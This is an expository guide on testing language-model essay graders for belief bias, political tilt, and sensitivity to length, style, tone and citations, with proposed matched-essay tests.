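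Comparing ranks would work better. If an instructor puts an essay 5th in a class of 40 and the model puts it 34th, somebody should read it again, ideally a colleague who doesn't know either mark. The model might have missed a subtle argument, or the instructor might have been tired. This check won't catch mistakes that the model and the instructor share, but it takes little work and leaves the decision with a person who can explain the mark to the student.

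## Testing whether a grader is swayed by the conclusion

A model's marks can closely match an instructor's because both are biased toward the same conclusions, and comparing their marks won't reveal this. Belief bias is judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by how well the conclusion is supported. The best language models now show almost none of it on short logic problems, but there is much less evidence on how they grade moral and political essays. A department can test for it by writing pairs of essays that argue about equally well for opposite conclusions and comparing the marks the model gives each pair.

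### Belief bias in syllogisms

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave 24 undergraduates four short passages each. The students had to assume that each passage was true and say whether a given conclusion followed. Every passage contained a syllogism, an argument with two premises and a conclusion. Two of the four were valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, and one argument of each kind had a believable conclusion. These are the versions about cigarettes, slightly reworded, with the acceptance rates for all topics:

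| Premises | Conclusion | Type | Students who accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | Valid, believable | 92% |
| No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | Valid, unbelievable | 46% |
| No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. | Invalid, believable | 92% |
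| No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. | Invalid, unbelievable | 8% |

Nearly everyone accepted the invalid argument with the believable conclusion. Its premises could be true even if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette, so the conclusion doesn't follow, although everyone knows it is true.

Three numbers summarize the results, in percentage points:

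- Effect of logic: (92 + 46)/2 − (92 + 8)/2 = 19
- Effect of belief: (92 + 92)/2 − (46 + 8)/2 = 65
- Interaction: (46 − 8) − (92 − 92) = 38

Believability mattered more than three times as much as validity. The two also interacted, with validity making a difference of 38 points when students disbelieved the conclusion and none when they believed it.

Two further experiments, with 64 and 32 students, found smaller effects of belief (about 39 and 50 points) and larger effects of logic (about 35 and 36 points). Belief had this effect in the last experiment even though the researchers told students twice to answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed logically, so reminding graders to ignore their opinions is unlikely to be enough.

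Most students in the second experiment also explained their answers. When the argument was valid but its conclusion unbelievable, 24 of the 25 students who mentioned both premises accepted it, compared with 5 of the 23 who didn't. But when the argument was invalid and its conclusion believable, 13 of the 17 who mentioned both premises still accepted it. Listing an essay's premises might therefore make a grader fairer to unwelcome conclusions without making them any stricter about welcome ones. The data don't establish this, since better reasoners may simply have mentioned the premises more often. For welcome conclusions, the grader could try to describe a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion false.

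### Poorer reasoning or a lower standard

Psychologists disagree about what causes this pattern. Some think people reason less carefully about conclusions they believe. *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, by Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, discusses a version of this view called selective scrutiny, in which people check the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. Others think people reason equally well whether or not they believe the conclusion, but need less convincing to call a believable one valid.

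A reader who applies a lower standard can look like a poorer reasoner. Suppose valid arguments feel, on average, one standard deviation more convincing than invalid ones. A strict reader might accept 34% of the valid arguments and 8% of the invalid ones, a gap of 26 points. A lenient reader who can tell them apart equally well might accept 99% and 92%, a gap of 7 points.

The simplest form of this explanation doesn't fit the second experiment by Evans and colleagues. Given how students treated the other three kinds of argument, about 97% should have accepted the valid ones with believable conclusions, but only 86% did. In 2010, Dube, Rotello and Heit tested a more flexible version, using people's confidence ratings for each answer. According to *The neural correlates of belief bias*, they concluded that believability only made people readier to say "valid". Stephens, Dunn and Hayes also defend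 this view in *Belief bias is response bias* (2019). Defenders of an earlier model replied that it fits plain "valid" or "invalid" answers well, and most studies collect only those.

In 2013, Trippas and colleagues found some support for both views. Believability consistently changed people's standards, but it also affected accuracy when people with high cognitive ability judged complex syllogisms with unlimited time. A philosopher marking an essay is in much the same position, so believability may affect instructors' accuracy as well as their standards.

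How a conclusion sways a grader affects whether their marks can be corrected. Suppose each side of a question has two essays, one that deserves 70 and one that deserves 55. A grader with a lower standard for welcome conclusions might give 74 and 59 to the essays they agree with, and 66 and 51 to the others. Subtracting 4 from the first pair and adding 4 to the second would fix this. A grader who doesn't check arguments for welcome conclusions might give 72 to both essays they agree with, and no adjustment can show which one deserved 55.

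*Bridging the grade gap*, which used marks from a large politics course, found that having several graders mark the same few answers was enough to correct for differences in how they used the scale. That correction would help if a grader's standard has shifted, but if the grader isn't checking the argument, someone else has to read the essays.

### Politics and instructors' marks

Myside bias, which leads students to leave out the other side, can also lead readers to rate arguments for their own side as stronger. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West found that it has little to do with intelligence, so being clever may not protect a grader from it. In a 2013 experiment by Druckman and colleagues, people rated arguments about oil drilling and an immigration bill. Their ratings shifted toward their own party's position only when the materials described the parties as polarized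 on the issue.

There is less evidence that instructors punish students for their politics. Al-Gharbi (2019) describes a study of more than 7,200 US undergraduates in which liberal students had slightly higher grades than conservative ones. The difference was less than a tenth of a point on a four-point scale after adjustment for SAT scores and background. He argues that instructors have little reason to mark undergraduates down over politics and many reasons not to, such as complaints and poor teaching evaluations. But overall grades include many courses in which politics never comes up. He also says many right-of-center students hide their views, so a small gap doesn't show what would happen if they wrote what they thought.

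The political scientists Paul Musgrave and Mark Rom tested experimentally whether grading in political science is polarized, and reported in 2015 that it did not seem to be. Bar and Zussman (2012), in *Partisan Grading*, did find differences between Republican and Democratic professors at an elite US university. Republicans spread their grades more widely than Democrats did, and gave Black students lower grades relative to white students. These differences concern students' race and the spread of grades, not what students argued.

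Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* reports an experiment in which teachers graded identical writing samples, presented as the work of either a Black or a white second-grader. The racial gap was 4.7 percentage points when teachers used a general grade-level scale, and almost zero when they used a rubric with specific criteria. A rubric may also help with political bias, but this is harder to test than racial bias, because changing an essay's conclusion means changing its argument too.

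### Belief bias in language models

Early work by Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues found that an argument's content strongly affected how models judged its logic. On syllogisms, the best models have largely overcome this. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 arguments. It subtracted each model's accuracy when logic and belief conflicted from its accuracy when logic and belief agreed. With equal numbers of all four kinds of argument, this difference equals the effect of belief calculated above, which was 65 points for the first group of students. The difference was 1.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.8 for GPT-OSS-20B. The best models have improved a lot since then.

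The average for all 14 models was 10.8 points, and Llama 3.2 3B had the highest figure, 46.9. But the larger figures are misleading, because the four kinds of argument were far from equal in number. The researchers counted nonsense conclusions, such as "some zimons are not glorps", as unbelievable. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments on which logic and belief agreed were invalid, compared with 20 of the 78 on which they conflicted. A model that called every argument invalid would therefore show a "belief bias" of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B came close to doing that, accepting only 16% of the valid arguments and about 2% of the invalid ones. Those rates would produce a gap of about 43 points even if believability had no effect on its answers.

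Asking a model to reason before it answers doesn't always remove the bias. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), one model told to reason step by step and ignore plausibility still accepted the conclusion that no birds are cows from premises that didn't support it. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that reducing an argument to its bare structure makes the bias much smaller. A grader could do the same to check one step of an essay, but grading the whole essay also requires judging whether its claims are plausible, and nobody can judge whether "all A are B" is plausible without knowing what A and B are.

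#### Moral and political arguments

These results don't show that the same models grade contested essays fairly. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) reports political tilts in how much emphasis models give to different arguments on contested topics. The paper studies what models write rather than how they grade, but a grader with a similar tilt might favor essays that use the arguments it tends to emphasize.

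Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, come closer to grading by having models rate the arguments from the Druckman experiment and a similar one. The models' ratings correlated moderately with people's in the first and hardly at all in the second. These correlations are hard to interpret because people's ratings depended partly on their party, and a fair grader shouldn't reproduce that. The models were also small or old. Claude 4.5 Haiku failed to give an opinion on the policies so often that the researchers had to leave it out of that comparison, so a department should check that its model will answer at all on topics such as abortion.

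The form of the question can also create an apparent bias. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested 23 model configurations, including Claude Opus 5 with thinking off, on logically equivalent moral questions. All of them favored a particular word, position or verdict, apart from any moral view they expressed. If a model answers "no" to "Is this a good argument for banning abortion?", it may only be showing a tendency to say no. Asking for a mark or asking the question both ways round avoids part of this problem.

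Information about the author can also affect a grade. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Grok 2 rated statements about politics and international relations less favorably when they were attributed to DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, even if it hadn't written them. *LLM judgement*, a University of Zurich article on the study, suggests evaluating texts with and without the source. For student essays, removing any information about the author is simpler.

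### The matched-conclusion test

Here are two short arguments with the same structure:

> Courts need jurors from every part of society, so the state may require people to serve on juries. Elections need voters from every part of society for the same reason. So the state may require people to vote.

> Political parties need members who join willingly, so the state may not require people to join one. Elections need voters who take part willingly for the same reason. So the state may not require people to vote.

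Each starts from a familiar case, gives a reason for it, and extends the reason to voting. Full essays would add an objection and a reply. A tester can then write a weaker version of each by deleting the reason, so that the first argument says only that the state may require jury service and may therefore require voting. This produces four essays, like the four kinds of syllogism. Suppose a model marks them as follows:

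| | The state may require voting | The state may not require voting |
|---|---|---|
| Reason included | 68 | 62 |
| Reason deleted | 64 | 52 |

On average, the model gives 7 more marks to essays that include the reason and 9 more to essays in favor of compulsory voting. Deleting the reason lowers the mark by 10 when the essay opposes compulsory voting but by only 4 when it supports it. Subtracting 9 marks from every essay in favor would make the averages equal, but the model would still deduct too little for a missing reason in those essays.

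The two arguments in this test may not be equally good. A critic could say that the comparison with parties is weaker, because joining a party means endorsing it, while a voter can always hand in a blank ballot. Adding a second grader with the opposite view helps separate a difference in quality from the effect of the graders' views. Suppose the first grader prefers the full essay in favor by 6 marks, and a grader who opposes compulsory voting prefers the full essay against by 2. If both are swayed equally by their own views, the essay in favor is better by (6 − 2)/2 = 2 marks, and each grader's view shifts the difference between the essays by (6 + 2)/2 = 4 marks.

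Two models can play these roles if they disagree. *MillStone* (2025), a test of models' opinions, found many disagreements. For example, Llama 3.1 8B strongly favored the US military's use of drone strikes, while Grok 3 mini strongly opposed it. Every model tested also took the "pro" side more often than the "con" side, so a tester should word the question in more than one way before deciding which side a model favors.

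People should write the essays, or at least edit them, because if one model wrote both essays in a pair, a difference in the writing could look like a bias in the grading. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), a model judge rated arguments as clearer and better supported when they went against the beliefs of the models that wrote them. The essays should also be about equally long, and neither should concede more than the other. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), which had models judge opposing stances on questions without a consensus, limited each answer to 100 words and used another copy of the model to make sure that no answer gave in to the other side.

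A single pair is weak evidence of bias, because the gap between the two essays' marks varies from pair to pair. If that gap has a standard deviation of 6 marks, the average over 9 pairs has a standard error of 2, so an average gap of 3 marks could easily be due to chance. With 36 pairs, the standard error falls to 1. The pairs should cover different topics, and each human grader should see only one essay from each pair, mixed in with ordinary work, so that nobody guesses the purpose of the test.

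A small gap between a model's scores for different conclusions can matter if the model uses a narrower range of scores than instructors do. If the range is as compressed as in the British psychology study, a 2-point preference could equal about 7 points on an instructor's scale. A simple way to detect this is to compare the effect of changing the conclusion with the effect of deleting the reason.

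### When an unbelievable conclusion should count

A grader might reply that an unbelievable conclusion really is evidence against an argument. This is partly right. Consider an essay that argues:

1. If you know that you have hands, you know that you aren't dreaming.
2. Nobody knows that they aren't dreaming.
3. So nobody knows that they have hands.

The argument is valid, so both premises can be true only if the conclusion is. A grader who gives the conclusion a 5% chance of being true can't consistently give more than a 5% chance to the premises both being true. The philosopher G. E. Moore answered skeptics in much this way, saying he was more certain of having hands than of any premise they could offer.

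But the grader still doesn't know which premise is false, and it may be very hard to find out. If each premise seems 80% likely and the two are independent, there is a 64% chance that both are true, so the conclusion should be at least 64% likely. The grader has to give up either some confidence in a premise or the belief that people know they have hands. An essay that forces that choice is good philosophy and may deserve a high mark from someone who is sure it is wrong. This reply also doesn't excuse the students in the syllogism experiments, because they only had to say what followed if the premises were true.

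A fair rule is that graders who disbelieve a conclusion should look for a bad premise, but take marks off only for a fault they can name. They should look just as hard at essays whose conclusions they accept, since the same faults are easier to miss there. In Cooper and colleagues' test, raters agreed on the strength of one critique while disagreeing about its conclusion, which shows that graders can judge the two separately in at least that case.

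The test should also use only questions on which well-informed people defend both sides. An essay in favor of torturing people for fun would need at least one terrible premise, so a grader who gave it a lower mark than an essay against torture would not be showing bias.

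## Testing for bias toward length, fluency and confident tone

A weak argument can get a high mark because the essay is long, reads well or has a confident tone. Writers could easily inflate their marks from older essay-scoring programs in this way, and early language models often gave longer answers higher marks. The newest models rarely raise marks for padding or invented citations, and often lower them. But some changes of style still strongly affect the marks they give, and the published tests mostly use short chatbot answers instead of philosophy essays. A department can run its own test by changing only the style in some copies of an essay and only the argument in another.

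### Length

In 2005, the SAT gained a 25-minute essay, which two graders each scored from 1 to 6. Salon (2005) reported that Les Perelman, a director of undergraduate writing at MIT, reviewed more than 50 sample essays released by the College Board. He found that he could guess the scores from the length, and said in an interview published by WUNC (2005), "I realized I could score it before I read it." The shortest essays, typically 100 words, got a 1, and the longest, about 400 words, got a 6. The Columbia Journalism Review quotes his estimate that someone who graded by length alone would be "right over 90 percent of the time".

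A correlation between length and score doesn't by itself show bias. A student who writes 400 words has room for an example and a reply to an objection, which would hardly fit in 100. The College Board's samples were also meant to show what each score looks like, so they may have left out exceptions such as a brilliant short essay. Studies of other essay tests found correlations averaging in the 0.60s. To show bias, a researcher has to make an essay longer without making it better and see whether the score rises.

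The same caution applies to models. In Rangel and Davalos' study of school essays, length had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the human scores but only 0.42 with the typical model's scores. Human graders may overvalue length, or the models may miss some of what longer essays add. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* found a similar gap on the same collection, with correlations of 0.71 for human graders and 0.47 for Llama 3.1 70B. On another collection, ELLIPSE, the correlation was higher for the model (0.33) than for human graders (0.18). Whether a model seems to overvalue length therefore depends a lot on which human graders it is compared with.

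Early research reported that LLM judges preferred longer answers more strongly than people did. This was a problem for AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge model compares chatbots' answers, because a chatbot could win more often by writing more. In 2024, Dubois and colleagues introduced a length-controlled version. It estimates how much length affects the judge's choices, then predicts how often a chatbot would win if both answers were equally long.

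The correlation between length and verdict now seems tiny. Norman and colleagues found it was below 0.011 for all 21 of their judges. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since a fair judge should prefer longer answers to the extent that they are better.

Experiments that change length directly give more mixed results. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) compared answers with padded versions about 2.8 times as long that were meant to be no better. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B and +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. When the shorter answer was instead cut off before the end, all five models tested chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, including those that had chosen the shorter answer over the padded one more often than not.

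Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) provide the best evidence on current models in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*. They gave judges a question with two answers, one better than the other, and then altered one answer. The 2026 models were GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. The table shows how many percentage points the altered answer's share of the verdicts rose or fell.

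| Change | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five 2026 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding in the worse answer | +13 | +2 | −1 to −4 |
| Padding in the better answer | +9 | −4 | −10 to −19 |
| Invented citation in the worse answer | +12 | −13 | −14 to −36 |
| Invented citation in the better answer | +6 | −14 | −32 to −39 |
| Emotional tone in the better answer | −16 | −61 | −55 to −77 |

Padding an answer made it more likely to win with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, but makes it less likely to win with the 2026 models. The first row shows little of this change because the worse answer rarely won even without padding, so its win rate had little room to fall. A test that pads only bad answers would therefore make the 2026 models look almost unbiased.

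The penalty may be fair. The judges were instructed to ignore length, but in the padding test both answers were correct and one was just clearer, so padding that answer may have removed its only advantage. Pryor would also mark down a padded philosophy paper. A grader can reasonably lower the clarity score for padding, but the argument score should stay the same.

### Fluency and formatting

In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates built the BABEL (Basic Automatic BS Essay Language) Generator, a program that writes grammatical nonsense full of features that scoring systems counted as signs of quality, such as long, rare words. Perelman reports in *BABEL Generator* that the program's essays consistently got high scores from every scoring system the team tried, including e-rater, which supplies one of the two scores for essays on the GRE. Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A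 College Paper* describes a BABEL essay that got 5.4 out of 6 from MY Access!, a writing tutorial program. A later test used longer essays, each made by shuffling together the sentences of two short BABEL essays. These also scored well, according to the National Education Policy Center.

Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, researchers at the company behind e-rater, responded with a way to detect BABEL essays. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* replies that this solves a nonexistent problem, because no student could use the generator during a test. Perelman worried that students could memorize impressive words and put them into ordinary weak essays. He seems to be right that a nonsense detector does little to prevent that.

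Language models detect nonsense much more reliably. Lukassen and colleagues also had the better answer's reasoning rewritten so that it made no sense but still reached the right result. After an adjustment for chance, GPT-3.5 Turbo missed about 35% of these flaws, while the 2026 models missed 2% to 10%. But the flaws were absurd. One solution to a problem about the price of a pen involved unicorn horns and a dragon's scale. Bad inferences in philosophy are usually more like the critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument, which sounded sensible and fooled Claude Opus 4.

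Formatting can affect which answer a judge prefers. Soumik showed judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with formatting such as headings and bullet points. On the same scale as his length test, the preference for formatting was between +0.40 and +0.76 for four models, and +0.10 for GPT-4o. On 30 of the pairs, those four models chose the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time. Two human readers chose it 57% of the time on average, close enough to half that they may have had no preference. Soumik's models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may differ, but it would still be wise to check whether adding the headings "Objection" and "Reply" raises an essay's marks.

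*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether changes to the prose alone affect grades. Informal language lowered essay scores by 1.9 points out of 10 with a Llama model as the grader and by 1.2 with a Qwen model. Grammar mistakes lowered them by 0.6 and 0.3 respectively. Most such changes had no significant effect on scores for mathematics and programming. The largest penalty equals 4.25 standard deviations, but that figure is high mostly because the scores varied little. Some penalty may be fair, since many essay rubrics ask for a formal style. But 1.9 points corresponds to 19 marks out of 100, or nearly two British degree classes, which is far too much for an essay whose argument hasn't changed.

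Emotion has the largest effect in the table. With every 2026 model, the better answer lost more than half of all verdicts when it was rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. Lukassen and colleagues note that the rewriting may also have made the answers less clear. One angry solution to a problem about car prices includes the phrase "for crying out loud", which few human instructors would welcome either. These results don't show how a model would mark a much milder case, such as an essay that describes animal suffering with some feeling.

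### Confident and hedged wording

In philosophy, a hedge may be part of the claim. Suppose two students argue that many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them a lifetime of pleasant illusions. One concludes that this "gives us some reason to doubt" that pleasure is the only thing worth having, and the other that it "proves" pleasure isn't. The argument supports at most the first conclusion, since people can be wrong about what is worth having. A grader who prefers confident writing would give the second student the higher mark despite the mistake.

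Other hedges only report how the writer feels. "I'm not sure, but", for example, can usually be cut without changing the argument. Most experiments on tone use hedges of this kind, so they show whether graders react to the wording but not whether graders can tell when caution is justified.

People seem to handle these hedges well, at least when they know the correct answer. For *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), three groups of three people judged whether 100 answers to factual questions were correct, using a reference answer. The group that saw neutral wording was right 87.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for confident wording and 87.0% for hedged wording. The study was small and only covered trivia, and people marking essays without an answer key might well rely more on tone.

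The models of the time did worse. On correct answers from GPT-4, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 92.7% to 73.7% when the answers contained hedges, and Llama 3 8B's fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4 Turbo's rose slightly. Confident wording didn't help either, and most judges did best with neutral answers. Hedging could also reverse a ranking. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to them.

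Later tests suggest that the effect is smaller in better models. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, made the worse of two answers more assertive and the better one less so. This overturned 35.3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct verdicts, 10.3% of o4-mini's and 5.9% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, because across all the biases in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched from right to wrong 384 times but also from wrong to right 291 times.

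The effect also depends on the judging procedure. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) found that making one answer more assertive shifted the probability of a verdict in its favor by 4 to 11 percentage points under the ordinary procedure. The shift was at most 2 points under the most resistant procedure and 8 to 14 under the least resistant. According to the paper, the largest shifts occurred because an assertive tone raised the scores for qualities such as fluency and authority. This looks like the halo effect and is a reason to be careful with a rubric that asks for a "confident voice".

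In one of the job interview examples in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B gave a score of 1 to a candidate who said of feedback, "I try to take it constructively and see it as a chance to grow". The paper suggests that "I try to" may have sounded unconfident. That is possible, but the model's explanation cited a lack of detail, which is a fair criticism of the answer.

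### Citations and model-written prose

Models' bias toward citations has reversed, as has their bias toward padding. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored answers with invented sources, while every 2026 model in the table disfavored them. This may be good judgment, because some of the citations were ridiculous, such as a quotation from Nelson Mandela supporting an answer about a bird leaving its nest. Lukassen and colleagues didn't test real citations, so a department should check that an accurate reference to Hume doesn't lower a student's mark.

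There is less recent evidence on self-preference, the tendency of a model to favor its own writing. Studies from 2023 and 2024 reported it. When Soumik had models choose between answers by Gemini and Claude, the models didn't consistently favor their own family. He also cites a 2026 study in which self-preference was not strongly correlated with a judge's ability, so more capable models may still have it. A grader may also favor model-written prose in general, as Qwen seemed to when it overrated bad critiques by language models more often than bad critiques by people.

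### The altered-essay test

Take an essay that has already been marked and write four new versions. Three change only the style, and the fourth breaks one inference but keeps the style. Here is how the central step of an essay on the pleasure machine might look:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | If people wanted only pleasure, they would plug in. Many would refuse. So it seems that many people want something besides pleasure. |
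| Padded | If people wanted only pleasure, and nothing other than pleasure, they would plug in to the machine. Many people, however, would refuse to plug in. So it seems that many people want something besides pleasure, and that pleasure is not all they want. |
| Polished | Anyone who cared for pleasure alone would plug in. Many would refuse. Many people, it seems, want more than pleasure. |
| Assertive | If people wanted only pleasure, they would plug in. Many would refuse. So many people obviously want something besides pleasure. |
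| Broken | If people wanted something besides pleasure, they would refuse to plug in. Many would refuse. So it seems that many people want something besides pleasure. |

The original is valid, though a critic could deny its first premise. The broken version isn't valid, because people who want only pleasure might also refuse the machine, for example if they expect it to break down. The two versions have the same conclusion and almost the same wording, so a grader who marks the broken one down has probably followed the argument.

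Suppose two models give these average marks for argument to 16 essays. The marks are invented.

| Version | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64 | 64 |
| Padded | 60 | 65 |
| Polished | 67 | 67 |
| Assertive | 64 | 65 |
| Broken | 52 | 62 |

Model A is much the better grader because it takes off 12 marks for the broken inference, while Model B takes off only 2. A also takes off 4 marks for padding, which it shouldn't do when scoring the argument, whereas the style changes move B's marks by 3 at most. But if the two effects simply add up, B would give a polished essay with the broken inference 62 + 3 = 65, one mark more than the sound original, so a student could more than make up for a fallacy by polishing the prose. A would give the same essay 55. The effects may not add up, and including a version that is both polished and broken would test this.

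B's preference for polish would matter even more if a developer used its marks for training, which can amplify a small bias.

A few precautions make the results easier to trust:

- Mark the original twice, in separate chats, to see how much the marks change by chance. Lukassen and colleagues did the equivalent for every prompt.
- Use enough essays, as in the matched-conclusion test. With 16 essays and a standard deviation of 4 marks, an average shift of 3 is probably real, but a shift of 1 could easily be chance.
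- Have the polished version written by a person, or by a different model from the grader. Otherwise self-preference could look like a preference for good prose.
- Ask a philosopher to check that the style changes left the argument alone. Zhou and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro for a similar check, and only 291 of 500 pairs in their length test survived it. A model may throw out exactly the pairs that fool it, which would make the bias look smaller than it is.

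The assertive version needs the most care. Replacing "it seems that" with "obviously" is borderline, and a strict grader could fairly deduct a mark for it. Replacing "suggests" with "proves" usually changes the claim, so a good grader should deduct more. A separate version with that change would be useful for testing whether the model detects overclaiming.

### What each remedy loses

The easiest remedy is to change the rubric. Telling a model to ignore length isn't enough, since the judges that gave padded answers lower scores had that instruction. In the 2024 study, special prompts reduced the effect of hedges but didn't remove it. Soumik combined a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and judging each pair in both orders. This raised agreement with people by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but made less difference for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Better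 agreement doesn't show that the preference for formatting went away.

For philosophy, a criterion such as "states the conclusion as strongly as the argument supports, and no more strongly" may work better than a blanket instruction to ignore tone, which would stop the grader from noticing overclaiming.

Adding essay length to model scores can bring them closer to human scores, but it also makes them depend more on length. Rangel and Davalos found that adding length to the average score of three models raised weighted kappa from 0.62 to 0.76, using 100 human-scored essays to set the formula. Length alone reached 0.69, which beat every open-weight model's unadjusted scores. In one version of the formula, doubling an essay's length adds about 0.96 to its score before rounding, on a scale from 1 to 6, while raising all three models' scores by one point adds only 0.57. A student could therefore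 gain a lot by padding, and Rangel and Davalos advise against using length when the scores have serious consequences.

An adjustment in the other direction, like the one for AlpacaEval, would remove the reward for padding, but it would also penalize a student whose essay is 300 words longer because it answers a serious objection.

A department could also have a model rewrite every essay in the same plain prose before grading. This should reduce the effects of polish, formatting and tone, but the model might repair a bad inference or delete a hedge that the argument needs. In the pleasure-machine example, it could turn the broken version into the original by "correcting" one sentence. Removing only headings, bold type and bullet points is safer. If a department rewrites essays, it should grade clarity on the original, and a person should read any essay whose argument score changes a lot after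 the rewrite.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned judges on pairs of answers in which the worse one had the misleading style, and report that this reduced bias while largely preserving the judges' general ability. Ordinary fine-tuning for evaluation doesn't guarantee less bias. Prometheus 7B, which was trained this way, reversed 68.4% of its correct verdicts in the assertiveness test, though its small size may be part of the reason. The training pairs for a philosophy grader would need to include some in which the more confident conclusion really is a mistake, because otherwise the grader might learn to treat "suggests" and "proves" as the same claim.

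## Testing whether graders recognize originality and insight

A grader who isn't fooled by padding or confident wording can still miss an essay's best idea. In several recent studies of scientific ideas, language models overrated the novelty of ideas written by other models. The newest study is more encouraging because GPT-6 Astra agreed with experts about as closely as experts agreed with each other. Apparently no one has published a test of whether people or models can pick out an important philosophical argument they haven't seen before, but a department could run a small one.

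### New to the student, new to the field, and insight

"Originality" can mean that an idea is new to the student, who worked it out independently, or that it is new to the field, because nobody has published it. Graders also use the word for insight, a point that changes how a problem looks, though an idea can be new without being insightful, or the reverse.

In 1948, Bertrand Russell described someone who looks at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time. The person has a true belief about the time but doesn't know what time it is. Russell used the case to show that true belief isn't enough for knowledge, a point Plato had already made. In 1963, Edmund Gettier used similar cases to show that even a true belief held for good reasons can fall short of knowledge. Respected philosophers had defined knowledge in roughly that way, and after Gettier's three-page paper the field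 began looking for a better definition. Russell could have used his clock to make Gettier's point, but he didn't.

A student who independently thinks of the stopped clock example today, and sees as Gettier did that a justified true belief may not be knowledge, has had an insight that is new to the student but not to the field. Work can also be new to the field without being insightful. For example, a student who counts the words in each of Gettier's examples may well be the first to do so, but the count shows no insight.

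A rubric can describe newness to the student fairly precisely, such as "gives an example or objection that isn't in the readings or lectures". An instructor can check that against a short list of texts, but the check shows only that the idea didn't come from the course. *Synthetic disenchantment* (Blog of the APA, 2025) argues that we can't tell whether something is creative without knowing how its maker produced it. A student who got an example from a chatbot could hand in the same paragraph as one who thought of it, so an instructor who wants to reward the thinking may have to talk to the student.

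Newness to the field is harder to write into a rubric. An instructor can't list a new idea, such as Thomson's reply to the argument against abortion, without having thought of it first. The rubric could say "makes a point that nobody has published", but graders can't check that from the essay alone. They need to know the literature, and few instructors know all of it even in their own specialty.

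Descriptions of insight tend to name the achievement without explaining how to recognize it. In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a group of philosophy students and scholars wrote their own rubric. A text can get its top mark for philosophical depth if it "powerfully challenges the foundations of the question itself". Gettier's paper does that, but an essay that declares all talk of knowledge meaningless might too. The rubric doesn't help graders decide which challenge is powerful.

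### How far experts agree

The evidence is mixed on whether experts agree less about originality than about other criteria. In the study of Korean essays, readers agreed poorly on the criteria for creativity. But in *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI systems that propose AI research, experts rating research ideas agreed least on soundness, not novelty. This may be because experts can judge novelty by comparing an idea with earlier papers, but to judge the soundness of an untested idea, they have to predict what would happen if someone tried it. Philosophers might agree more on soundness than on novelty, since they can check an argument's logic on the page.

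There seem to be no published figures on how reliably philosophy referees pick out important papers. In *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel treats publication in a leading journal as evidence that a paper is worth reading, but he calls that evidence imperfect and gives no data. Later citations wouldn't settle the question, because papers in famous journals get more readers. If journals released referees' original ratings of accepted and rejected papers, researchers could compare papers that one journal rejected and another of similar standing published.

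### The Dennett experiment

Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, tested whether people could tell a philosopher's answers from a language model's imitations. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on most of Daniel Dennett's work, including 15 books and 269 articles. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and asked the model each question four times, keeping every answer. Participants saw all five answers to a question and tried to pick Dennett's.

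| Group | People | Picked Dennett's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary research participants | 98 | 24% |
| Blog readers | 302 | 48% |
| Experts on Dennett | 25 | 51% |
| Guessing at random | | 20% |

The researchers had expected the experts to get 80% right. The experts got about 51%, which is what someone would score by recognizing Dennett's answer 39% of the time and guessing the rest of the time. They did much better than chance, but they often mistook the answers of a now very old model for Dennett's.

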